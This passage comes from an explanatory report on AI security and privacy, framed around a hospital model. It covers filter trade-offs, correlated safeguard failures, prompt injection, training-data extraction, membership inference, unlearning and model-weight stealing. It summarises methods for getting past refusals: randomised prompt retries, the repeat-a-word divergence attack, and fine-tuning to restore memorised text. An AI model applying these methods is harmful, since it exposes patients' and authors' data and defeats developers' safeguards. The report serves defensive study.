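OpenAI reports that Astra does better than GPT-5.6 on both counts. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also wrongly refused more legitimate ones. Tests like these tend to use deliberately difficult prompts, so they don't show how many of a clinic's ordinary requests a model would refuse. The hospital company would have to measure that on its own notes.

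Even a small error rate can affect many customers. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests are attacks, and a filter catches 90% of them but also blocks 1% of harmless requests. It stops 90 attacks and 999 legitimate requests, so about eleven of every twelve blocked requests are mistakes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned customers that the company's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, and that a flagged task would stop if the customer was using the API.

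### Why several safeguards can fail together

Developers increasingly combine safeguards, which the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* calls defence in depth. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor for suspicious patterns, and ban accounts. OpenAI also makes its models refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers risky. Astra by itself refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company relies on the other safeguards to catch much of the rest.

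A model and its filters rarely fail independently. The filters are usually language models or similar networks, trained on many of the same known attacks, so an attack disguised to get past one layer may well get past the others. Suppose the model and two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures were independent, only 0.1% of attacks would get past all three. If each filter instead missed 60% of the attacks that had already got past the previous layer, 3.6% would get through, 36 times as many.

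An adaptive attacker makes the overlap worse by searching for an input that gets past every layer at once. Nasr and colleagues found such inputs even against several filters combined. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office messages, such as notes about company policy, and a filter strict enough to block them would also have blocked real notes. Filters are still worth having because they stop careless attackers and force skilled ones to work harder.

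Monitoring and account bans can use evidence from many requests. A ban limits how often an attacker can try, at least until he opens another account. It does little against prompt injection, because the account being used belongs to the victim. None of these outer layers protects a model whose weights are public.

The hospital company would be better protected with at least one safeguard that doesn't depend on interpreting text. If it connects the model to email, for example, an ordinary program could block messages to any address the clinic hasn't approved. The model might still follow a hidden instruction in a referral letter, and every filter might miss it, but the program would not send the patient's records to an unapproved address.

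## How training data leaks from a model, and how to prevent it

The hospital model could reveal a patient's records even without access to email, because it may have memorised some of them in training. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a piece of training data as memorised if someone can reconstruct it by examining the model in any way. Memorised data can leak in three main ways.

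In verbatim extraction, the attacker gets the model to write out training text word for word, such as a note containing an identity number. In membership inference, the attacker has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training set, as in the earlier example of the disease registry. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record and uses the model to fill in the rest, for example by entering a patient's age, town and date of surgery to get the diagnosis. Model inversion is similar but recovers what a typical member of a group looks like, not any one person's record. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) calls membership inference the most general form of leak and treats extraction and attribute inference as stronger attacks.

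Attribute inference can succeed even when a model hasn't leaked its training data. A model that has learned that most people on metformin have diabetes will guess the diagnosis correctly for patients whose notes it never saw. To measure the leak, an assessor has to test the model on patients whose notes it was trained on, repeat the test with a model trained without those notes, and count only the difference in accuracy as memorisation.

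### Planting canaries and completing openings

The hospital company's test plan includes 200 identity numbers planted in fake notes. Testers call such strings canaries, a name they also use for decoys in a test environment. If each number has ten random digits, the chance of guessing a particular number is one in ten billion, so a model that completes it almost certainly learned it from the training data.

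The test can also detect weaker traces. The company can calculate the probability that its model assigns to any continuation, so a tester can compare the planted number's probability with those of 9,999 random numbers that were not in the training data. If the model had learned nothing about the planted number, that number would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ranking first. Planting some canaries once and others ten times shows how quickly the risk grows with repetition. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which models leaked planted strings more often when the strings appeared more often in the training data.

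A company has to plant canaries before training, so canaries can't show what the downloaded starting model had already memorised. A canary made of random digits is also unlike ordinary writing, so the test probably shows something closer to the worst case than to the typical note.

To test whether a model has memorised real text, assessors usually take 100 tokens from a training document, enter the first 50, and check whether the model produces the other 50 exactly. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) call what this test finds discoverable memorisation, and distinguish it from extractable memorisation, which covers only what an attacker can get without having the training data. The front clinic that enters the opening line of a real note is somewhere between the two, since it has that line but not the rest of the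 note.

A single attempt gives only a yes or no, but most chatbots choose their words partly at random and may succeed on a later try. Cooper and colleagues therefore calculate the probability p of the whole continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

p = P(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

If the model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 90%, the probability p of generating the whole passage is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so the passage appears about once in 200 tries. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorised if p is at least 0.1%. To check that this threshold doesn't include passages the model merely guessed, they ran the test on a novel published after the models' training. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage had a probability above 10^−13%.

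### Comparing models trained with and without a record

The simplest test for membership uses the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a record. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so a low loss suggests that the record was included. But a routine note about a sprained ankle has a low loss even if it wasn't included, because it resembles thousands of others.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that an attack's overall accuracy can be badly misleading. They trained an image classifier on half of a dataset of 50,000 images, then used the classifier's loss on each image to guess which half it came from. The guesses were right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack was most confident, only 48% had been in the training set, which is slightly worse than random guessing.

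Their alternative, the Likelihood Ratio Attack or LiRA, compares the model with others trained with and without the same record:

1. The tester trains many "shadow" models on random parts of similar data, so that some include the record and others don't.
2. The tester measures the record's loss in each shadow model and fits one normal curve to the losses from models that included the record and another to the rest.
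3. The tester measures the record's loss, ℓ, in the model under test.
4. The tester divides the height of the first curve at ℓ by the height of the second:

Λ = p(ℓ | trained with the record) / p(ℓ | trained without it)

A large Λ means the record was probably in the training data. For example, a note's loss might average 2.0 in models trained on it and 3.0 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.3 each. If the loss in the tested model is 2.2, Λ is about 28. For the sprained ankle, the two curves would almost coincide and Λ would stay close to 1 whatever the loss.

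Carlini and colleagues also argue that testers should report an attack's true positive rate (the share of members it correctly identifies) at a fixed, low false positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly identifies as members), such as 0.1%. At low false positive rates, LiRA found ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

Even an attack with a low false positive rate can make mostly wrong accusations if few of the candidates are members. Suppose an attack finds 5% of members with a false positive rate of 0.1%. If half of the candidates are members, 98% of its accusations are right, but if only one in 1,000 is a member, fewer than 5% are right. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's precision fell substantially under realistic conditions when developers had taken standard steps against overfitting (fitting the training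 examples much better than new ones). It recommends LiRA mainly for ranking records by risk.

Training the shadow models takes most of the test's compute. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) notes that reliable estimates typically need dozens of them, which is impractical for large models. The hospital company could probably run the test, since it only has to repeat its fine-tuning. The developer of the starting model would have to repeat its pre-training dozens of times, which is hardly feasible.

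### What researchers have extracted

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training data word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Each passage came from just one document in the training data, so a model can memorise text that isn't widespread on the web. The researchers had to confirm the passages by searching the web by hand, and those they confirmed made up only about 0.00001% of the training data.

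Nasr and colleagues automated the check for memorised text in 2023. They first prompted nine open models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each, and searched the training data for matches of at least 50 tokens. Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output was memorised, and each model yielded hundreds of thousands or millions of different memorised passages.

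The same method found almost nothing in ChatGPT, apparently because OpenAI had trained it to answer like an assistant instead of continuing a text. But when the researchers asked it to repeat one word forever, it drifted into ordinary web text, some of it from its training data. This prompt made ChatGPT produce training data 150 times as often as in normal use. For $200 in API fees, the researchers extracted more than 10,000 training examples, which they confirmed by checking the output against nine terabytes of web text. This showed that the assistant training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. The attack didn't work on the other commercial models they tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing it.

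More recent research has focused on books, partly because of copyright lawsuits. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books, starting a new 100-token window every ten characters. Most models had memorised little of most books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel so thoroughly that the researchers could generate a nearly perfect copy from the book's first few words.

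Commercial models have refusals and filters meant to prevent this. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If it refused, they sent randomly altered versions of the instruction until one worked. They then repeatedly asked for more. To exclude coincidences, they counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

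| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Attempts to get past the refusal | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | None needed | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | None needed | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 5,179 | $1.37 |

These are single runs with different settings, so they can't be used to rank the companies' security. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it may have refused to continue rather than run out of memorised text. The runs recovered 10% or less of most of the other books and, as expected, nothing from a novel published after the models were trained.

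An attacker who can fine-tune the model may not need any of the book's text to extract it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through the providers' services, and DeepSeek-V3.1 through a third-party service. They trained the models to expand plot summaries into full passages, a task that a company selling a writing assistant might reasonably choose. They then gave the models summaries of excerpts from 81 copyrighted books left out of the fine-tuning, and sampled 100 answers for each excerpt.

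Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's answers covered about 7% of a book on average, with no copied passage longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels was enough to make them reproduce books by more than 30 other authors. Fine-tuning on invented stories had little effect, which suggests that fine-tuning on the novels let the models reproduce text they had memorised in pre-training.

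The headline percentages include matches of only five words, many of which would not matter in court. In the cross-author experiments, about 77% of the matched text was in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% was in runs of 50 or more. The worst cases are still serious. For GPT-4o, runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

The web contains many copies and quotations of famous books, so how often a model reproduces them is a poor guide to how often it would reproduce a patient's note. The GPT-2 result is more relevant to the hospital company, but GPT-2 is old and the result doesn't include a rate for medical notes, so the company has to measure that rate itself.

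### Membership inference on language models

For years, researchers could not tell whether membership inference worked poorly on language models because the attacks were weak or because the models leaked little about which texts they were trained on. Some studies reported good results, but they used newer texts as the non-members, so an attack could succeed just by detecting that a text was recent.

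Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the compute-intensive version of the test in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights on web text, and used 128 shadow models for each LiRA attack. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

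When the models went through their training data once, as is common in large training runs, the best AUC was just under 0.7. Larger models were not consistently more exposed. For example, the AUC was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for one with about a billion. Repeating the data had a clearer effect, raising the AUC for a model with 140 million weights from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

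These results are fairly reassuring about pre-training, although leading models are far larger than any in the experiment. They are less reassuring for the hospital company, because developers often train on a small fine-tuning dataset several times. Carlini and colleagues also warn against judging privacy by the AUC, because an attack can identify a few people with certainty and still score barely above 0.5.

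Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the records most exposed to membership inference were easy to extract. Of the 1,000 records with the highest LiRA scores in one model, 713 had been in the training data. But even the easiest of them to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A model that passes an extraction test can still fail a membership test, so an assessor needs to run both.

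### Why a low average can hide exposed records

Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is useful to an attacker. For the hospital company, 0.1% of two million notes would be 2,000.

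Cooper and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the sampled passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, but it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. At a threshold of p = 1%, they could extract 90.89% of the first Harry Potter novel but only 0.38% of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers suing Meta.

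Repetition probably explains much of this difference, since each extra copy gives training another chance to reduce the error on the same words. But rare records can also be exposed. A model can predict a routine note from thousands of similar ones, so leaving that note out of the training data changes little. If only one patient in the dataset has a particular enzyme disorder, no other note helps the model predict the details, and training can reduce the error on that note only by memorising some of those details. The patients with the most recognisable illnesses may therefore be the easiest to detect in the training data.

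An assessor should report the most exposed records as well as the average. The company can use LiRA to rank the notes, then have someone read the top few hundred and decide which to remove. It should repeat the ranking over several training runs, because Hayes and colleagues found that predictions about individual records often changed with the random order of the training data.

### Collecting less and removing duplicates

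The hospital model doesn't need patients' names, addresses or identity numbers to draft discharge summaries, so the company can replace them with placeholders before training. This prevents the most obvious leaks, but a rare diagnosis together with a date and a small town may still identify someone. If tests show that the last million notes hardly improve the summaries, the company could also train the model on fewer notes, since it can't memorise notes that aren't in its training data.

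Removing duplicates should help in principle, because models memorise repeated text more readily. Doctors often copy yesterday's note and change a line, so the company would have to look for near-copies as well as exact ones. Removing these copies would also reduce the repetition that makes a single patient stand out.

The evidence that removing duplicates works is weaker than one might expect. Nasr and colleagues tested two versions of Pythia, a family of research models, one trained on the original dataset and the other on a version without duplicates. In the models with 6.9 billion weights, memorised text made up 0.548% of the output with duplicates in the training data and 0.596% without them. One possible reason is that removing duplicates shrinks the dataset, so a developer who trains for the same length of time shows the model each remaining text more often. More (2024), in *Towards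 More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, found that combining different prompts, model sizes and training stages could extract up to twice as much, even after removing duplicates.

Training for fewer passes over the data is another easy precaution. In the 2026 reassessment of LiRA, standard methods against overfitting gave strong protection without reducing accuracy. The tests covered only known attacks, though, so they don't guarantee protection for the patient with the rare disorder.

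### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy does give a guarantee, because it limits how much any one record can change the trained model. More exactly, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from randomness in training. A smaller ε (epsilon) means the two datasets give more similar results. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases that exceed the e^ε limit, and developers set it far below one divided by the number of records.

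To achieve this, developers change how the model learns from each batch of examples:

1. The program picks a random batch.
2. For each example separately, it computes the gradient, which here means the change in the weights that would reduce the error on that example. If the gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the program shortens it to C. This step, called clipping, stops any one example from having a large effect.
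3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C, which hides whether any particular example was there.
4. It divides the total by the batch size and updates the weights.
5. A separate calculation, called privacy accounting, tracks the total ε and δ over all the steps. Developers choose the noise and the number of steps so that the total stays within their limit.

The definition directly limits membership inference. Let S be the set of models that would lead an attacker to say "this record was in the training data". If the record was there, the probability of getting such a model is the attack's true positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false positive rate. So for any attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet,

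true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With ε = 2 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the limit is 7.39 × 0.1%, or about 0.74%, plus δ. The table shows how quickly the limit weakens as ε grows.

| ε | Most members an attack can find at a 0.1% false positive rate (plus δ) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 40% |
| 8 | No useful limit (the formula gives 298%) |

At this false positive rate, the formula stops being useful once ε passes about 6.9. A model trained with ε = 8 may still resist every known attack, because noise and clipping make memorising harder, but the developer has to show this by testing.

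The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a patient has several notes and the company protects each note separately, the patient's ε is the ε per note multiplied by the number of notes. With ε = 2 per note, a patient with four notes has only the ε = 8 guarantee. The company should therefore treat all of a patient's notes as one record and clip their combined gradient, although this will probably make the summaries worse.

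### What private training costs

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion weights that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. At its release, Google called it the largest open-weight model trained this way. Its privacy guarantee has ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10^−10. Each batch contained about 518,000 text sequences, because the same amount of noise has less effect when it is spread over more examples.

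The guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, not individual people or documents. It treats repeated sequences as separate records, and Google's method for choosing data could include the same document up to seven times, although for most sources it was fewer than three. If a sequence appears twice, its effective ε is 4, and the limit in the table rises from 0.74% to 5.5%. With seven copies, no useful limit remains. Removing duplicates therefore makes differential privacy more effective, in addition to any protection it provides on its own.

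Google tested the model on about a million training samples, giving it 50 tokens from each and checking whether it produced the next 50. Google found no memorised text, even when it counted continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%. All the ordinary Gemma models Google tested had memorised a detectable amount.

The privacy came at a considerable cost in quality, as these benchmark scores show.

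| Benchmark | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google estimates that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Gemma 3 also benefits from a newer training method, so privacy doesn't account for the whole gap. The particularly low score on general knowledge makes sense, because a model that can learn little from any one text will have trouble with facts that appear in only a few texts.

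A company can instead start from an ordinary model and use differential privacy only when fine-tuning. This costs less and would protect the hospital's patients, whose notes are added at that stage. But Google's researchers warn that calling such a model "private" can be misleading, because it may still reproduce personal data from pre-training. The hospital company should say which data the guarantee covers.

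### Filtering the output

A filter can compare each answer with a list of protected texts and block close matches. Filters reduce leaks, and Liu and colleagues attribute some of Gemini's lower scores to them. But a filter that looks for exact copies will miss a copy with a few changed words, and one that checks each answer separately may miss a long text that arrives in pieces. Ahmed and colleagues avoided the commercial safeguards partly by limiting the length of each reply.

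The hospital company can use a simpler rule because it knows what a summary should contain. An ordinary program can block any name, date of birth or identity number that isn't in the note the doctor has just entered. This would stop the model from inserting another patient's details, whether memorised or made up, but an attacker could still learn a diagnosis, which has no fixed format.

Membership inference doesn't require the model to write out anything secret. The company can make the attack harder by withholding the probabilities behind each answer from customers, but researchers have developed versions that use only the model's final answers.

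### Why unlearning often leaves the data behind

A patient may ask the company to delete her record after the model has learned from it. The certain way to comply is to retrain the model without the record. Unlearning methods instead adjust the finished model, typically by training it to do badly on the unwanted data while keeping its performance on everything else. The model then stops producing the data but may still contain the information.

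Quantising a model compresses it by rounding its weights. This can restore unlearned data, because unlearning often changes the weights so slightly that rounding cancels the change. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.41 to 0.44, both versions round to 0.4. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that if most changes are smaller than half the gap between allowed values, the compressed model will behave much as it did before unlearning. Companies routinely compress models to save money, so a company could undo a deletion without anyone attacking the model.

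Other recovery methods need only the ability to send prompts. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes research in which sampling several answers, instead of taking the most probable one, brought back most of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. Repeating important words from the deleted text could also work. Tests that look at only one answer per question will miss both.

Fine-tuning can have the same effect. Liu and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 405B from different stages of training. The base model readily reproduced books, but the version trained as an assistant hardly did. After they fine-tuned the assistant on Murakami's novels, it reproduced most of the memorised text again. This is indirect evidence about unlearning, because Meta's assistant training was not an attempt to delete particular books, but it shows that a model can retain a lot of memorised text that it rarely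 reproduces.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) uses a very small network to study why this happens. A network often stores several features in the same internal numbers, so deleting one also damages another. In the clearest case, two features point in opposite directions along a single axis, and removing the axis removes both. Training can avoid this damage by leaving the unwanted feature in place and blocking its effect on the output. The experiment tested features rather than training records, but the same conflict probably arises when a developer wants a model to forget one patient but remember how to treat her disease.

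Newer methods resist compression better. *KUDA* (2026) reports that rounding the weights to eight or four bits did not consistently restore what its method had removed. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) makes a similar claim, but its results are mixed. After four-bit compression, the model did no better on deleted books, but its score for knowledge of deleted news articles rose by 9.4 points to 28.8. A method that resists compression may still not resist fine-tuning.

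To test a claim that data was deleted from a model, an assessor can compare the model with one that was never trained on that data. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, recommends compressing the model in several ways and checking whether the deleted information returns. It also recommends briefly training both models on the deleted material. If the model being tested learns the material faster than the comparison model, it probably still retained some of it. A third test is to train a simple program to read the information from the model's internal activity.

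For the hospital company, fine-tuning again from the starting model is safer, as it was with the contractor's notes. It could collect deletion requests and do this once a month, using an output filter for the patients concerned in the meantime. It would also have to delete every copy of the old weights, including those in backups and on any forgotten test server.

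## Copying a model's function from its answers

A customer may be able to work out a model's weights, or something nearly as useful, from its answers, and deleting old copies of the weights doesn't prevent this. The difficulty depends mostly on how close a copy they want.

### Accuracy, fidelity and the weights

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes several goals that people often confuse. A copy matches the original's accuracy if it does the task equally well. It has high fidelity if it gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones, and perfect fidelity if it does so on every possible input. The most ambitious goal is to recover the original's weights.

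Suppose the hospital company's X-ray program and a rival's copy each label 940 of 1,000 images correctly. If they never mislabel the same image, they disagree on 120 images. The copy is then as accurate as the original, but its fidelity is only 88%.

A rival who wants to sell a similar product needs accuracy and would prefer not to copy the original's mistakes. Fidelity matters more to someone preparing another attack. The attacker can test altered X-rays on the copy, unobserved, until one fools it, and then send that image to the original. When Jagielski and colleagues tried this with their closest copies, the images that fooled the copy always fooled the original too. An attacker who recovers the weights can also inspect the model's internal workings.

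For most common networks, nobody can recover the exact weights from answers alone, because doubling the weights going into a neuron (one of the network's small calculating units) and halving those coming out leaves the answers unchanged. Researchers who report recovering a network's weights therefore mean that they found weights that produce identical or nearly identical behavior.

An attacker can copy most of a model's accuracy with few queries. Jagielski and colleagues used 250 queries to a classifier that reads house numbers in photographs to train a copy that was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the original. They also had about 73,000 similar unlabeled photographs, which a real attacker would have to collect.

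High fidelity is much harder to reach by training. In a test on pictures of clothing, the researchers trained copies with the same random starting weights and order of examples as the original. The copies still agreed with the original on only 93.7% of test pictures and 65.7% of random images, because small variations in how the chips do arithmetic add up during training. An attacker who wants a closer match has to calculate the weights instead of training a copy.

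### Solving for the weights of a simple model

The calculation is easiest for logistic regression, a classifier widely used in medicine. It multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds the results and a fixed number b (the bias), and turns the total into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b))

Rearranging the formula gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

If the API returns p, the attacker knows the left side and has chosen every x on the right. Each query therefore gives one linear equation with d + 1 unknowns, the weights and the bias. As long as no query repeats information from the others, d + 1 queries are enough to find them all. With two inputs, the attacker needs three:

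| Input (x₁, x₂) | Returned p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | b = 0 | b = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1 | w₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | w₂ + b = −2 | w₂ = −2 |

The attacker can now calculate the answer for (1, 1), which is 0.269, without querying the model, and no longer has to pay for predictions.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, a company that let customers sell access to their models, and then copied them through the ordinary API. Copying a model on Amazon that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries, 70 seconds and $0.07. Copying one trained on census data took 1,485 queries and $0.15, partly because they first had to discover how Amazon grouped the numerical inputs. Both copies agreed with the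 originals on every input tested.

The number of queries needed to copy a model depends on how many unknown weights it has, not on how much data it was trained on. Someone could therefore copy a model for a few cents even if its owner spent years collecting the training records.

BigML's models were decision trees, which sort each input through a series of conditions, such as whether a loan exceeds a certain amount, until it reaches an endpoint with an answer. A tree has no equation to solve, so Tramèr and colleagues used the precise confidence figure that BigML returned with each answer. The figure usually differed between endpoints, so it showed which one an input had reached. They found the tree's conditions by changing one value in the input at a time and noting when the figure changed. Extracting a credit-scoring tree with 26 endpoints took 1,150 queries.

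The researchers also used a copied model to recover training data. A known attack could reconstruct faces from a face-recognition model, but doing this for all 40 people in the training data would have taken about 800,000 queries. They instead copied the model with 41,216 queries and ran the attack on the copy, on their own machine.

### Recovering a network from changes in slope

Neural networks have more complicated equations, but many of the older ones use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which an attacker can exploit. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, z, and outputs max(z, 0), so it is "off" when z is negative and "on" when z is positive. As an input changes steadily, the network's output follows a straight line until some neuron switches on or off, and then the slope changes.

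Suppose that one neuron among many contributes 5 · max(0, 2x₁ − 4x₂ − 6) to the output. An attacker who can see the output but not the formula could proceed as follows:

1. He keeps x₂ at 0, increases x₁, and finds that the slope changes at x₁ = 3. This is a critical point, where the neuron switches.
2. At (3, 0), he measures how much the slope changes in each direction. It changes by 10 along x₁ and by 20 along x₂, so the second weight is twice as large as the first. The other neurons don't switch here, so their contributions cancel out when he compares the two sides.
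3. He increases both inputs together. The slope changes by 10, whereas it would have changed by 30 if the weights had the same sign. The weights must therefore be proportional to (1, −2) or (−1, 2).
4. The neuron's weighted sum is zero at the critical point, so the bias is −3 for the first pair of weights or 3 for the second.

The attacker can't tell whether the original used 5 and 2 or 10 and 1, but this doesn't matter, because 10 · max(0, x₁ − 2x₂ − 3) is the same function. He does need to choose between the two pairs of weights, because they make the neuron active on opposite sides of the critical point. With a single neuron, he could choose by seeing which side has flat output. With hundreds of neurons, many others are active at the same time and hide the difference.

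Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended this kind of attack to networks with several layers. Once the attacker knows the first layer, he can calculate its outputs and start on the second. Deeper layers are harder to extract because he can't control their inputs directly. Some of the earlier neurons are also off at any given critical point, so the weights attached to them can't be recovered from that point. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes the usual remedy of finding more critical points for the same neuron and combining the information from them.

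The main obstacle in 2020 was choosing the right sign for each neuron. In the general case, the attack had to try every combination in a layer, which for 256 neurons means 2^256 possibilities. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, found a way to test neurons individually. The attacker starts at a critical point and changes the input slightly, in a direction that strongly affects the chosen neuron but barely affects the others. A change that turns the neuron on passes through to the output, while the neuron blocks a change in the opposite direction. Other neurons add some noise, so the researchers repeated the test at 200 points for each neuron. The time needed now grows as a power of the number of neurons instead of doubling with each one.

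These attacks need the network's numerical scores. If the X-ray program returns only "pneumonia" or "clear", the attacker can't measure a slope, but he can still find where the label flips by taking two X-rays with different labels and repeatedly testing the image halfway between them. The boundary between the labels is made of flat pieces that meet at bends. Many of these bends occur where a neuron switches, so the attacker can use them in place of the changes in slope.

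*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first hard-label attack to recover an equivalent network, and tested it on networks with up to 100,000 weights. Finding the signs still took exponential time. A team including Carlini published a faster method in 2025, but *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) questioned whether it is always fast, because a neuron that almost never switches leaves very few bends to find.

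Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, then worked out the signs from bends the attacker had already collected, without further queries. They say theirs is the first complete attack on trained networks with many layers that uses only the labels the model returns. The table shows the sizes of the networks in these experiments.

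| Source | What the attacker sees | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Scores | 1 hidden layer, about 100,000 weights | Recovered with about 3 million queries in under an hour |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Scores | 2 hidden layers, about 4,000 weights | Recovered with about 370,000 queries |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Scores | 8 hidden layers of 256 neurons, 1.2 million weights | Signs only, in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer |
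| Ito and colleagues | Labels | 4 or 6 hidden layers of 16 neurons | Recovered except for neurons that never or almost never switch on; over 98% of labels agree |

The largest network in the table is the one the researchers did not fully recover, because in that experiment they tested only the step that finds the signs. Ito and colleagues measured agreement on random noise, so their 98% doesn't show how often the copy would agree with the original on real pictures.

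All of these experiments rest on assumptions that favour the attacker. He knows how many layers and neurons the network has, he can send it any numbers he likes, including ones that look nothing like an X-ray, and the network calculates with high precision. Researchers have started to relax some of these assumptions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) deal with networks whose layout the attacker doesn't know. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) sped up one of the slowest steps of the label-only attack by several orders of magnitude and applied the attack to LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network.

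### Recovering the last layer of a language model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovered some of the weights of language models OpenAI was selling. It began with the last layer, whereas the attacks on ReLU networks begin with the first.

A language model turns a prompt into a list of internal numbers, and the length of this list is called the model's width. The last layer multiplies the list by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the width, so the scores can't vary independently. One version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, computes 32,000 scores from only 4,096 numbers.

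A toy model with four tokens and a width of two shows how an attacker can use this. He sends three prompts and writes down the scores:

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The third column is the second minus the first, so it adds nothing new. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent columns it has, which is two here. However many prompts the attacker sends, every new column will be some combination of the first two. He can conclude that the model's width is two without seeing its internal numbers.

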